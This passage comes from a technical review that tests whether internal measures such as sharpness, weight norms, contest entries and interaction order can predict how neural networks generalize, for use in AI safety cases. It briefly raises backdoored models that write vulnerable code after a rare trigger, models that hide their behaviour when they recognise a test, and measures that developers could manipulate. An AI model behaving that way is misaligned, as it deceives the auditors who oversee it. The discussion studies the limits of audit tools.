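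The first set consisted of 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, which was wide enough for a useful statistic to show a correlation. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. With the correction for output scale, sharpness neatly separated the models trained with dropout or a similar technique from those trained without it, but the two groups did not differ clearly in test error. Without the correction, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.

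Another set contained 72 versions of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on a large collection of captioned images. All but one had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on ImageNet. Sharpness did not indicate which versions had the lowest ImageNet error. On shifted data, such as sketches, artistic renditions and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the sharper versions consistently did better.

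The experiment most relevant to safety cases used BERT, a language model. Other researchers had fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 of the resulting models. All 50 had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test, but they differed greatly on sentences designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share the same words. In one category of these sentences, accuracy across the fine-tuned models ranged from 5% to 55%. An internal statistic could add the most in a case like this, where the standard test gives a developer no reason to prefer one model to another. But the correlation between sharpness and error on these sentences never exceeded 0.04.

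### The link to learning rate

Andriushchenko and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment to look for the reason. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept only those with a training error of 1% or less. They measured the sharpness of these models using 12 definitions and several radii.

Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and the same use of mixup (a technique that blends pairs of training images), sharpness had a strong positive correlation with test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation fell to 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for another. Among the vision transformers, sharpness had no strong positive correlation with test error even within groups trained the same way, and the overall correlation was −0.68 without the correction for output scale. Trends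 in weight spectra within a family of models likewise disappear or reverse across families.

Sharpness was a better indicator of the learning rate. Networks trained with higher rates were flatter. Gradient descent, the simplest form of training, shows why. In a direction with curvature h, each step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time and the network cannot settle there. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out curvatures above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows curvatures up to 200.

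A high learning rate often helps a network trained from scratch, which would make flat networks look better. In fine-tuning, it can overwrite useful features learned earlier from much more data. This would explain the CLIP results, where the versions fine-tuned at lower learning rates were sharper and stayed closer to the robust original. To the extent that sharpness reflects the learning rate, measuring it gives developers information they already have, because they chose the rate. An outside auditor who doesn't know the rate could learn something about it from sharpness, but would also need to know whether a high rate had helped or harmed the model.

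A toy model suggests that no definition of sharpness will work for every dataset. For a network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that one form of average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the input weights, while the corresponding worst-case form equals the largest of them. If one network has input weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and another has (2, 2, 2, 2), the first is flatter by the average-case measure (4 against 8), but the second is flatter by the worst-case measure (2 against 4). Which network does better on new data depends on whether the true pattern involves one input or many, so a researcher would need to know something about that pattern to choose the right definition.

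### Measuring unevenness instead of steepness

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, accept that existing measures correlate poorly with performance on new data, and blame the way these measures summarise the Hessian. The trace reflects the average eigenvalue, and the largest eigenvalue only the extreme. They argue that what matters is how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions. Their measure takes the Hessian of a single layer, divides each eigenvalue by the total to obtain shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and computes:

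Rényi sharpness = −(1/(1 − q)) ln Σ pᵢ^q

This is the negative of the Rényi entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of shares is distributed. The order q sets how much weight the largest shares get. With q = 2, four equal eigenvalues give −1.39, while eigenvalues of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give −0.65, which counts as sharper.

Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 changes neither result, so rescaling whole layers has no effect on the measure. But the measure also doesn't indicate how much the loss rises, so minima that are steep or shallow in every direction get the same score. The argument from displaced curves implies that the steep one should do much worse. Rényi sharpness may still be a useful statistic, but its success would not confirm the original theory about flat minima.

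Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and other collections of small images, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and training algorithm. They report that Rényi sharpness correlates strongly with the generalization gap throughout, and more strongly than older measures do. The correlation remained strong when they trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with mixup and stronger augmentation, which they tested because these settings had broken the correlation when Andriushchenko and colleagues pooled their networks in their 2023 study. It was also strong in that study's sets of 56 ImageNet models and 72 CLIP models, where the older measures again did poorly.

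The way Zhang and colleagues chose q is one reason for caution. They tried 37 values and plotted the one with the highest correlation for each task, which they could identify only because they already knew the gaps. They gave the older measures a similar advantage by trying 13 radii, so all the correlations are probably too high. The inflation is limited, because among 56 models with no real relationship between statistic and gap, the best of 37 independent attempts would reach a Kendall's τ of only about 0.2 on average. Zhang and colleagues also found that q values of 0.5 and 1.5 work reliably across tasks, and that in 1,451 of 1,630 cases the shape of a layer's Hessian spectrum correctly indicated whether the best q was below or above 1. A more convincing test would fix q and the layer in advance and then apply the measure to new models.

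The other problem is that the two groups mostly predicted different quantities. Andriushchenko and colleagues concentrated on test error, while Zhang and colleagues predicted the generalization gap. If one model has a training loss of 0.8 and a test loss of 1.0, and another has 0.3 and 0.9, the first has the smaller gap (0.2 against 0.6) but the second does better on new data. This distinction matters most for the ImageNet models, because their developers did not train them to fit the training data perfectly. A statistic could rank the gaps of those 56 models correctly and still fail to identify the most accurate ones. The reruns also leave out the BERT models and the shifted images, which were the most relevant to a safety case.

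### Adding complexity and changing the scale

Another response is that sharpness is only part of the explanation. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four measures of sharpness with four of complexity, making sixteen pairs. Three of the complexity measures depend on the size of the weights. The fourth, the function norm, measures the overall size of the model's outputs on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's average output.

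They kept sharpness and complexity as separate measures. They looked for pairs of networks in which one was lower on both, and counted how often that network nevertheless had the larger generalization gap. This contradiction rate would be about 50% if the pair of measures were useless. They also calculated a contradiction rate for each measure alone, using every pair of networks. The table shows some of the results. Small-scale sharpness is the trace of the adaptive Hessian, and large-scale sharpness is the average rise in loss after random changes to the weights, with a standard deviation of half of each weight's size.

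| Networks | Small-scale sharpness | Large-scale sharpness | Function norm | Large-scale sharpness and function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without normalisation | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| WideResNet | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet without normalisation | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| Vision transformer | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
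| Vision transformer without normalisation | 39.4% | 32.0% | 17.2% | 12.8% |

The combination in the last column had a contradiction rate below 10% in ten of the twelve settings that Cheng and colleagues studied, so its success does not depend on choosing a new pair of measures for each setting. It also did well when they pooled networks with different architectures, where combinations using weight size often failed.

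However, the last column omits every case in which the two measures disagree, which makes the combination look better than it is. In the published results for the ResNet18 without normalisation, large-scale sharpness is wrong on 19.1% of pairs of networks and the function norm on 16.2%. Their joint contradiction rate of 1.5% is possible only if they disagree on about a third of the pairs. The combination is therefore right on about 66% of all pairs, wrong on about 1%, and gives no answer for the other 33%. That could suit a developer who is screening models and can test the undecided cases, but it is less helpful to someone who has to reach a verdict on one particular model.

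None of the sixteen combinations worked well for the WideResNet without normalisation. The lowest contradiction rate was 27.7%, barely better than the 29.1% for the function norm alone. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would solve this or some other factor is missing. As with the free-energy formula, the exception showed up only because the test results were known.

The function norm is the most reliable complexity measure in the study, but it also complicates the idea of replacing behavioural tests, because researchers compute it by recording the model's outputs on reference examples. These examples don't need correct answers, which helps when labelled data are scarce. But a model that hides its usual behaviour when it recognises a test could do the same on the reference examples.

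### Do the newer results answer the 2023 findings?

The training experiments support the correlations found for older forms of sharpness. A contradiction rate of 84.8% for small-scale sharpness in vision transformers corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 1 − 2 × 0.848, or about −0.70. This is close to the −0.68 that Andriushchenko and colleagues found for vision transformers on CIFAR-10, although the datasets and exact measures differ. In both studies, the flatter transformers usually did worse.

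The better results for ResNets are also consistent with the earlier paper. Cheng and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum (how much each update carries over from previous ones), but not augmentation or mixup. Andriushchenko and colleagues had also found strong correlations among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings.

The new finding is the effect of scale. Measuring sharpness with large changes to the weights instead of tiny ones cut the contradiction rate of sharpness alone from 55.4% to 13.3% for ResNet18. Switching between the trace and the largest eigenvalue usually brought a much smaller improvement. This suggests that some earlier studies measured sharpness too close to the minimum. That problem cannot yet explain all the negative results, because Andriushchenko and colleagues tried several radii and reached the same conclusion,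 and Cheng and colleagues did not test the ImageNet, CLIP or BERT models.

The two newer papers also differ on which scales of weight change are legitimate. When Zhang and colleagues computed the older measures, they excluded changes that raised the loss substantially, reasoning that such changes take the network out of the valley whose shape they wanted to measure. Random changes of half of each weight's size may be large enough to do this. If changes of that size predict the gap best, the useful quantity may be a network's general resistance to damage rather than the flatness of its minimum. A laboratory and a regulator would have to agree on the scale before either could interpret the other's figures, and the theory of flat minima does not determine what it should be.

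The evidence is also limited to relatively small models. Cheng and colleagues used only classifiers of small images, with 24 to 58 networks in each setting. The largest models in any of these studies have around 100 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest language model in the weight-spectrum surveys. Developers of such large models rarely train dozens of complete versions with different settings, so they would have no comparable set of models in which to check the correlation.

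A more basic problem with using sharpness as evidence about hidden behaviour is that all these measures average over ordinary training examples or random samples of them. If a model writes vulnerable code only after a rare trigger, and the sample does not contain the trigger, the measure leaves out the loss on that behaviour. Two models could then have similar sharpness but behave very differently when the trigger appears. In the BERT experiment, where no one had planted a trigger, sharpness similarly did not separate models that did equally well on the standard test but very differently elsewhere.

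Sharpness at a well-chosen scale could help a developer decide which versions of a model to test first, if those versions share an architecture and training recipe. The evidence for wider use depends heavily on the definition, scale, order and layer chosen, and researchers have often chosen these when they already had the test results. Fixing these choices in advance and scoring the resulting measures on unseen models would be a much stricter test.

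## Comparisons of many measures and a prediction contest

Most of the studies so far tested a few statistics at a time, on networks whose test results the researchers already knew. From 2019 onwards, several groups computed dozens of measures on the same networks, looked for conditions where each one failed, and in one case hid the test results from the people who proposed the measures. All the networks classified small images, and the researchers judged every measure by how well it predicted ordinary test accuracy. None of this work shows whether a statistic can reveal rare or hidden behaviour.

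### More than 40 measures on the same networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 generalization measures on convolutional networks, a standard design for images. They varied seven settings, with three values for each: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the training algorithm. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and the main results come from these networks. The preprint's total of more than 10,000 networks also includes five repetitions of the experiment and a further run on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The abstract of the 2020 conference version gives the total as over two thousand.

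Training stopped when a network's training loss reached 0.01. Without this rule, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of the difference in their gaps.

Even on a set like this, a high Kendall's τ can mislead. A statistic that reflected only a network's depth, and ordered networks of equal depth at random, would reach a τ of 0.36 across all the networks, because depth had a strong effect on the gap in this study. Jiang and colleagues therefore introduced an adjusted rank correlation, Ψ. They computed τ within groups of three networks that differed in only one setting, averaged the results for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. The depth-only statistic gets a Ψ of 0.11, because it helps with only one of the seven settings.

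Many of the measures came from theoretical bounds on test error and describe the size of the weights. The simplest is the norm of all the weights, and a variant measures how far the weights moved from their starting values. The spectral measure multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, adds up these products and takes the square root. A network with two routes, one with weights of 2 and 3 and the other with weights of 1 and 2, has a path norm of √(36 + 4), or about 6.3.

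Margin measures use the network's outputs instead. The margin on an example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Jiang and colleagues summarised a network by the 10th percentile of its margins on the training data. In theory, smaller norms and larger margins should both be associated with a smaller generalization gap.

The table shows results for some of the measures. Each of the last three columns gives the average τ when only the setting named in that column changed. A good measure has values close to 1 throughout.

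| Measure | τ, all networks | Ψ | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, original form | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Inverse margin | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.59 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
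| Norm of all the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.91 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.53 |
| Spectral measure | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 |

The best measure was a form of sharpness. Jiang and colleagues measured how much a network's weights could change, relative to each weight's size, before the worst-case change raised its training error to about 10%. Most sharpness research uses smaller changes, so this result fits the later finding by Cheng and colleagues that sharpness predicts the gap better when it is measured with larger changes. The PAC-Bayes measures (from a theory that bounds the error of networks with randomly perturbed weights) also did fairly well.

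A Ψ of 0.52 means the measure correctly ordered roughly 76% of the pairs of networks that differed in one setting. Jiang and colleagues also ranked the networks by their true gaps after adding random errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and got a Ψ of 0.49. Testing a network with 20% error on 400 new images gives an uncertainty of about two percentage points. So the best of more than 40 measures was about as informative as a test on a few hundred held-out images, which makes it useful mainly when no such images are available.

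More surprisingly, the spectral measure had a negative correlation with the gap for all seven settings, so networks that it rated as more complex tended to do better on new data. Depth is probably part of the reason. If each layer's largest stretching factor is 2, the product of these factors is about a thousand for ten layers and about a million for twenty, yet the deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps. Dropout also shrank the gap while increasing several of the norms. A user could reverse the spectral measure and get a fairly good predictor, but the theory behind the measure gives no reason to do so, and most of its information came from depth, which the user can get directly from the network's design.

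Jiang and colleagues also tested simple rules of thumb, for example that a higher learning rate or more dropout gives a smaller gap. When only dropout changed, the dropout rule had a τ of 0.97, compared with 0.15 for the best sharpness measure. Applying the matching rule to whichever setting had changed would give an average τ of 0.59 over all seven settings, higher than the Ψ of any measure in the table. A developer who knows the settings would therefore have learned little from the statistic, as with sharpness and the learning rate.

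### Scoring by the worst environment

Ψ is still an average, and *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that averaging hides the failures that matter most.

Suppose researchers compare two measures in ten environments, each with 100 pairs of networks. An environment is one particular change, such as going from three layers to four with everything else fixed. A measure is right about a pair if it is higher for the network with the larger gap. Measure A is right about 95 pairs in each of nine environments and wrong about all 100 in the tenth. Measure B is right about 80 pairs in every environment. On average, A is right 85.5% of the time and B 80%, but a developer working in the tenth environment who relies on A will choose the worse network every time. Adding 90 more environments in which A is right about 95 pairs would raise its average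 to 94% without helping that developer.

To find such failures, Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and varied the learning rate, width, depth, dataset and amount of training data. They trained each combination of settings with ten random seeds, so each environment had 100 pairs. They then scored 24 measures, derived from those in the earlier study, by the share of pairs each got wrong in its worst environment. This took about 1.6 million comparisons.

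Each of the 24 measures failed in at least one environment, where it predicted the wrong direction for every pair. Chance differences between training runs do not explain this, because Dziugaite and colleagues had discarded environments in which the change of settings made too little difference to the gap. They kept 328 of the 4,000 environments in which only the width changed.

Scoring a measure by its worst result is severe, and its score can only stay the same or get worse as researchers add environments. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have limited scope, and they used the failures to look for those limits. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. The effect of depth was much harder to predict, and many measures failed in most of the environments where only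 depth varied.

A safety case has a stated scope, so in principle it could use a measure that works only under certain conditions. The developer would have to show that the model met those conditions, and the results for depth suggest this could be difficult. One PAC-Bayes measure worked well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely when they went from four to five, and the theory behind the measure gives no reason to expect that difference.

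The two studies also differ in their average results. When only depth changed on CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than chance on average, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that did well. The two groups used different ranges of settings, and most of Jiang's networks used dropout while none of Dziugaite's did. A correlation measured on one collection of networks may therefore not hold on another, even when both consist of small image classifiers trained on the same data.

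### A contest on unseen networks

Keeping results secret is the best protection against choosing a measure to fit them. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) sets out the rules of a contest that did this. Participants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a single number, which was meant to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. The organisers ran the code on networks the participants could not see.

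The contest used 550 networks in eight groups, called tasks, which were numbered 1 to 9 because the organisers never released task 3. Participants could download tasks 1 and 2. For tasks 4 and 5, they could see their scores on a public leaderboard but not the networks. Scores on tasks 6 to 9, which included datasets absent from the earlier tasks, decided the winner. Almost all the networks had close to 100% training accuracy, so ordering them by generalization gap was the same as ordering them by test error. This removes the ambiguity that complicated the newer results on sharpness.

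The organisers scored entries by conditional mutual information. For each pair of networks, they noted which had the higher value of the measure and which had the larger gap, then calculated how much knowing the first reduced uncertainty about the second. They did this within groups of networks that shared certain settings, so that a measure could not score well just by tracking a setting such as depth. They divided the result by its maximum possible value and used the lowest figure across the different choices of shared settings as the score.

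The scores usually appear on a scale from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage of correct answers. If the two possible orders of a pair are equally common, a measure that is right about a share p of the pairs scores

100 × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

A measure that is right about 60% of pairs scores about 3, one that is right about 75% scores 19, and one that is right about 90% scores 53. The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a measure that is wrong about 75% of pairs also scores 19. The organisers averaged the scores over tasks, so an entry could predict in the right direction on one task and the wrong direction on another without losing points. Ignoring direction is a serious omission for someone who has to decide whether a high value is a good or bad sign about a new model.

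Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which multiplied two quantities. The first, the Davies–Bouldin index, measures how well a network's internal activations separate the classes. For two classes, it adds the spread within each class and divides by the distance between their centres. If both spreads are 1, the index falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as the distance between the centres grows from 4 to 10. The second quantity was based on how often the network misclassified equal blends of two training images from the same class. Natekar and Sharma also entered a measure based on the margins of blended images, and another based on the margins of images altered by changes such as flips and contrast adjustments.

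In *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, the runners-up, Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), altered the training images and penalised a network whenever its answer changed. They flipped or cropped the images, raised their brightness or colour saturation, erased parts of them or reduced them to outlines. The penalty was larger when a mild alteration, such as a flip, changed the answer than when a drastic one did. The researchers set the size of each penalty by trial and error.

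*Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (Lassance et al., 2020) describes the third-placed entry, which also used blended training images. All three leading teams therefore ran the networks on inputs that were not in their training data. Their entries used internal activations to varying degrees, but they were also partly behavioural tests. The runner-up's entry was almost entirely behavioural, since it relied on the networks' answers and their confidence in them.

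The table gives the scores for each task. The last column is for a later method that used synthetic images, and a dash means the later comparison left out that task.

| Task | Winning entry | Winner's margin entry (blended images) | Runner-up | Third place | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 52.59 | 6.07 | 62.62 |
| 2: SVHN | 32.05 | 47.33 | 20.62 | 6.44 | 34.72 |
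| 4: CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 31.79 | 43.22 | 57.81 | 15.42 | 52.80 |
| 5: CINIC-10, without it | 15.92 | 34.57 | 24.89 | 10.66 | 53.56 |
| 6: Oxford Flowers | 43.99 | 11.46 | – | – | – |
| 7: Oxford Pets | 12.59 | 21.98 | – | – | – |
| 8: Fashion-MNIST | 9.24 | 1.48 | 13.79 | 16.23 | 30.25 |
| 9: CIFAR-10, augmented | 25.86 | 20.78 | 11.30 | 2.28 | 33.51 |

The winning entry averaged 22.9 on the four final tasks, which corresponds to ordering about 77% of pairs correctly, assuming its rankings were never systematically reversed. Its scores on those tasks ranged from 44.0 on photographs of flowers to 9.2 on pictures of clothing. It scored zero on task 1, even though the networks in that task ranged from 67% to 86% in test accuracy.

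Natekar and Sharma also ran some of the older measures on the two public tasks. Sharpness, the most successful measure in the study by Jiang and colleagues, scored 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 15.9 on SVHN. Natekar and Sharma's implementation may differ from the best earlier version, but the result further suggests that a measure's success on one collection of networks does not easily transfer to others.

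Scores on the leaderboard tasks, whose results were visible, were a poor guide to scores on the hidden tasks. The runner-up's best entry fell from 41.8 in the public phase to 10.6 in the final. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, relays the organisers' figures of a 76% drop for the runner-up and a 41% drop for the winner. The winner's figure appears to compare two different entries. The winning team's best average on the leaderboard tasks was 38.9, from the margin entry with blended images, which fell to 13.9 in the final. The winning entry averaged only 23.9 on the leaderboard tasks, the lowest of the team's three, and barely fell in the final.

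This matters to anyone who must choose a statistic in advance. The draft rules allowed one final submission per team, but the leading teams report scores for three. If Natekar and Sharma had been limited to one and chosen it by leaderboard score, they would have submitted the margin entry. They would still have beaten the runner-up, but with a score of 13.9 instead of 22.9.

Mouton also reports the organisers' explanation for the large drops: alterations that suit one dataset may not suit another, and developers had trained some of the networks on altered images. For instance, a left-right flip leaves a photographed cat recognisable but can make a digit unrecognisable. Someone has to understand the data to pick suitable alterations, and that person could often write an ordinary test too.

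The organisers have since published the networks, so later results no longer come from a blind test. The highest average on the final tasks that Mouton knew of in 2024 was 24.2, only slightly better than the contest winner's. It came from *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* by Schiff and colleagues (2021), who blended training images in varying proportions and summarised how quickly accuracy fell. Mouton points out that researchers working after the release do not say whether they avoided using the final tasks while designing their measures.

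### Generating the missing test data

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, took the more direct approach of generating test images when none are available. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the same images as the classifiers. A GAN consists of a generator that produces images and a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones. They then generated a new labelled set and measured each classifier's accuracy on it. They used the drop from training accuracy to accuracy on the synthetic images as the predicted generalization gap.

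On task 1 of the contest, this method scored 62.62, while the best of the top three teams' methods scored 52.59. On task 9 it scored 33.51, and their best score was 25.86. It was also ahead on tasks 5 and 8, but the winning team's margin entries did better on task 2 and the runner-up did better on task 4. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues did not tune the GAN to any of the tasks. They left out tasks 6 and 7 because the flower and pet datasets were too small and too unevenly divided among the classes to train a GAN without special adjustments.

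The method can also predict a network's actual accuracy, which is more useful for a safety case than a ranking. The other contest entries do not provide such an estimate. On a separate collection of 756 networks, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues used accuracy on the synthetic images as an estimate of test accuracy, with no further fitting. The estimate accounted for 93% to 99.5% of the variation in test accuracy, depending on the type of network and dataset.

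However, the strongest predictor on four of the six tasks that Zhang, Gupta and colleagues tried was a behavioural test, not an internal statistic. The researchers gave the classifiers generated inputs in place of the missing test data and judged their outputs. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) make a similar point in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, where they write that the method is useful in practice but does not connect any characteristic of a network to how well the network generalizes.

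Synthetic data can make up for a shortage of good test data, but they do little about rare triggers or evaluation awareness.

### Small changes in training, large changes in the measure

Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues asked whether a measure moves in the right direction when the gap changes. It is equally important that the measure should stay roughly constant when the gap does not change. Zhang and Louis (2025) tested a range of measures for this stability in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. They kept the data and architecture fixed, made one small change to the training procedure, and compared the change in the measure with the change in test error.

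The path norm did badly because it varied enormously between three training procedures that gave almost the same test error. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 networks on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a common training algorithm, the path norm was around 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell steadily as the amount of data grew. With Adam, another common algorithm, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer followed a steady trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it was between 100,000 and a million for small training sets and fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the data increased.

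Zhang and Louis's graphs use logarithmic scales that cover many powers of ten, so a fall in test error from 10% to 8% would be hard to see. The path norm may therefore have partly reflected small but real differences between the networks, but a millionfold change is far out of proportion to any such difference. The table from Jiang and colleagues shows an early sign of this problem. The path norm ranked networks well when depth changed, but its τ was only 0.05 when the learning rate changed.

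The path norm can also keep changing after a network has learned its training examples. With Adam at the higher learning rate, it rose from about 0.01 to about 1 during training and was still rising after training accuracy reached 100%. Under gradient descent with momentum, it fell slowly at that stage. Two laboratories that stopped training at different times could therefore report quite different values for networks that behave almost identically.

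Zhang and Louis discuss the objection that a measure should respond to the training algorithm, because the algorithm affects which solution a network reaches. They agree that it should respond when the network's behaviour changes, but they criticise measures that swing widely when predictions and test error stay nearly the same.

To isolate that case, Zhang and Louis constructed pairs of training runs with identical predictions. Many networks contain normalisation steps that cancel out the overall size of the weights, so multiplying all the weights by 10 does not change the output. They proved that, for networks in which this holds for all the weights, a developer can raise the learning rate at every step, adjust the weight decay to match, and get the same predictions throughout training with ever larger weights. If the scale grows by 0.05% per step, the weights are about 150 times larger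 after 10,000 steps. In their experiments, the original PAC-Bayes measure, previously one of the steadier measures, grew by several orders of magnitude while test error stayed essentially the same. If a law set a threshold on such a measure, developers could therefore easily manipulate the measure.

The PAC-Bayes measure also failed to reflect how difficult a dataset was. Zhang and Louis computed it for the same architecture trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the photographs in CIFAR-10, in increasing order of difficulty. The measure had almost the same value for all three, although test error differed clearly between them and fell fastest with more data on the digits and slowest on the photographs. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the measure had a respectable Ψ of 0.36, but they ranked networks within one dataset at a time, so their test could not reveal this flaw.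 A developer could therefore get similar values for a model that is almost always right and one that is often wrong.

Zhang and Louis also found a measure that does track difficulty. It is based on the probability that a network with random weights, rather than the trained ones, would give the correct answers on the training data. Random networks tend to produce simple patterns, so they match the labels of an easy dataset more often than those of a hard one. PAC-Bayes theory turns this probability into an upper bound on the error. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly, stayed close to the actual test error, reproduced the way the error fell with more data, and rose smoothly as they replaced more of the labels with wrong ones. For technical reasons, they computed it on two-class versions of the datasets.

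The bound is stable partly because it leaves out everything that happens in training. Zhang and Louis estimate the probability with a mathematical approximation to very wide networks, using only the architecture and the training data, so any two models that share these receive the same value, however differently their developers trained them. They acknowledge that the approximation ignores how real networks learn new internal features, which can strongly affect how quickly they improve with more data. The bound can help explain why a type of network does well on a type of data, but an auditor cannot use it to judge whether one finished model is better than another.

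## Input-level experiments on interaction order

The leading entries in the prediction contest altered the inputs and recorded how the networks responded. Research on interaction order also begins with altered inputs, but uses the responses to break each output down into the combinations of input parts that produced it. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed this approach. The group wants to judge deep neural networks (DNNs) the way people often decide whether to trust someone, by understanding the reasoning behind that person's behaviour (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*). Zhang co-wrote all the studies used as evidence here, so they are not independent of one another, although some criticise or correct earlier ones.

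### Breaking an output into interactions

To analyse one input, researchers divide it into n parts, such as words or image patches. They mask some parts, for example by replacing them with an average value, and run the network on what remains. Let v(T) be the network's output when only the parts in the set T are visible. In most experiments, v is the log-odds the network gives to the correct answer, so the researchers need to know that answer.

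The interaction effect of a set of parts S is:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of parts in S. The formula takes the output with all of S visible and subtracts the effects of the smaller combinations. Suppose an input has two parts, a and b, with v(∅) = 0, v(a) = 1, v(b) = 1 and v(ab) = 5. Then I(a) = 1, I(b) = 1 and I(ab) = 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, so the network adds 3 to its output only when both parts are visible. The effects add up to 5, the output for the whole input. John Harsanyi introduced the formula in game theory in 1963 to describe what a coalition gains by cooperating.

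The order of an interaction is the number of parts in S. In "it was raining cats and dogs", the words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" may together push a language model towards the meaning "heavy rain". That would be an interaction of order 4, and masking any of the four words would remove it.

For any masked version of the input, the effects of all combinations of visible parts add up to the network's output. This follows from the formula and holds for any function, even one that returns random numbers, so it is no evidence that the interactions reflect the network's reasoning. A more informative claim is that a small number of interactions is enough. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed every effect for several small networks and found that 80–95% were close to zero. An input with ten parts has 1,024 possible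 combinations, so roughly 50 to 200 would remain.

The group has also proved that the number of strong interactions is small under three conditions, which Cheng and colleagues list. The network must not use interactions above a certain order, its average output must rise as more parts become visible, and its confidence must not fall too quickly as parts disappear. These conditions are plausible for an image classifier that can recognise partly hidden objects. The limit on order is a problem for a safety case because it rules out by assumption any behaviour that depends on a long and specific combination of inputs.

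Most of the later papers add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one of their parts is visible. Suppose a film review is negative (v = 1) if it contains "boring", "disappointing" or both, and v is 0 otherwise. The original formula needs three effects to describe this (1, 1 and −1), while a single OR interaction with an effect of 1 is enough. The description is shorter, but researchers now have to decide how to divide the output between the two types of interaction.

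*Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this choice matters. The group's existing method searched for the division that gave the fewest strong interactions. Chen and colleagues ran it twice on the same BERT language model with the same input, changing only the starting values of the search. Only 21% of the 100 strongest interactions in each run overlapped. An auditor could therefore get two quite different accounts of the same decision, both of which reproduce the model's outputs.

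The proposed remedy is to analyse several networks together and favour interactions that they share. This produced much more agreement between networks, including between BERT models of different sizes. However, because the method favours shared interactions, greater agreement does not show that the recovered interactions are the ones each network uses.

### Do simple interactions carry over to new data?

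Zhou and colleagues tested whether interactions of different orders have similar effects on training and test data. For each class, they averaged the effect of every set of parts over the training examples and again over the test examples. To calculate similarity, they took the smaller and the larger of each set's two averages, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If one interaction has an average effect of 2 in training and 1 in testing, and another has an average effect of 1 in both, the similarity is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or about 0.67.

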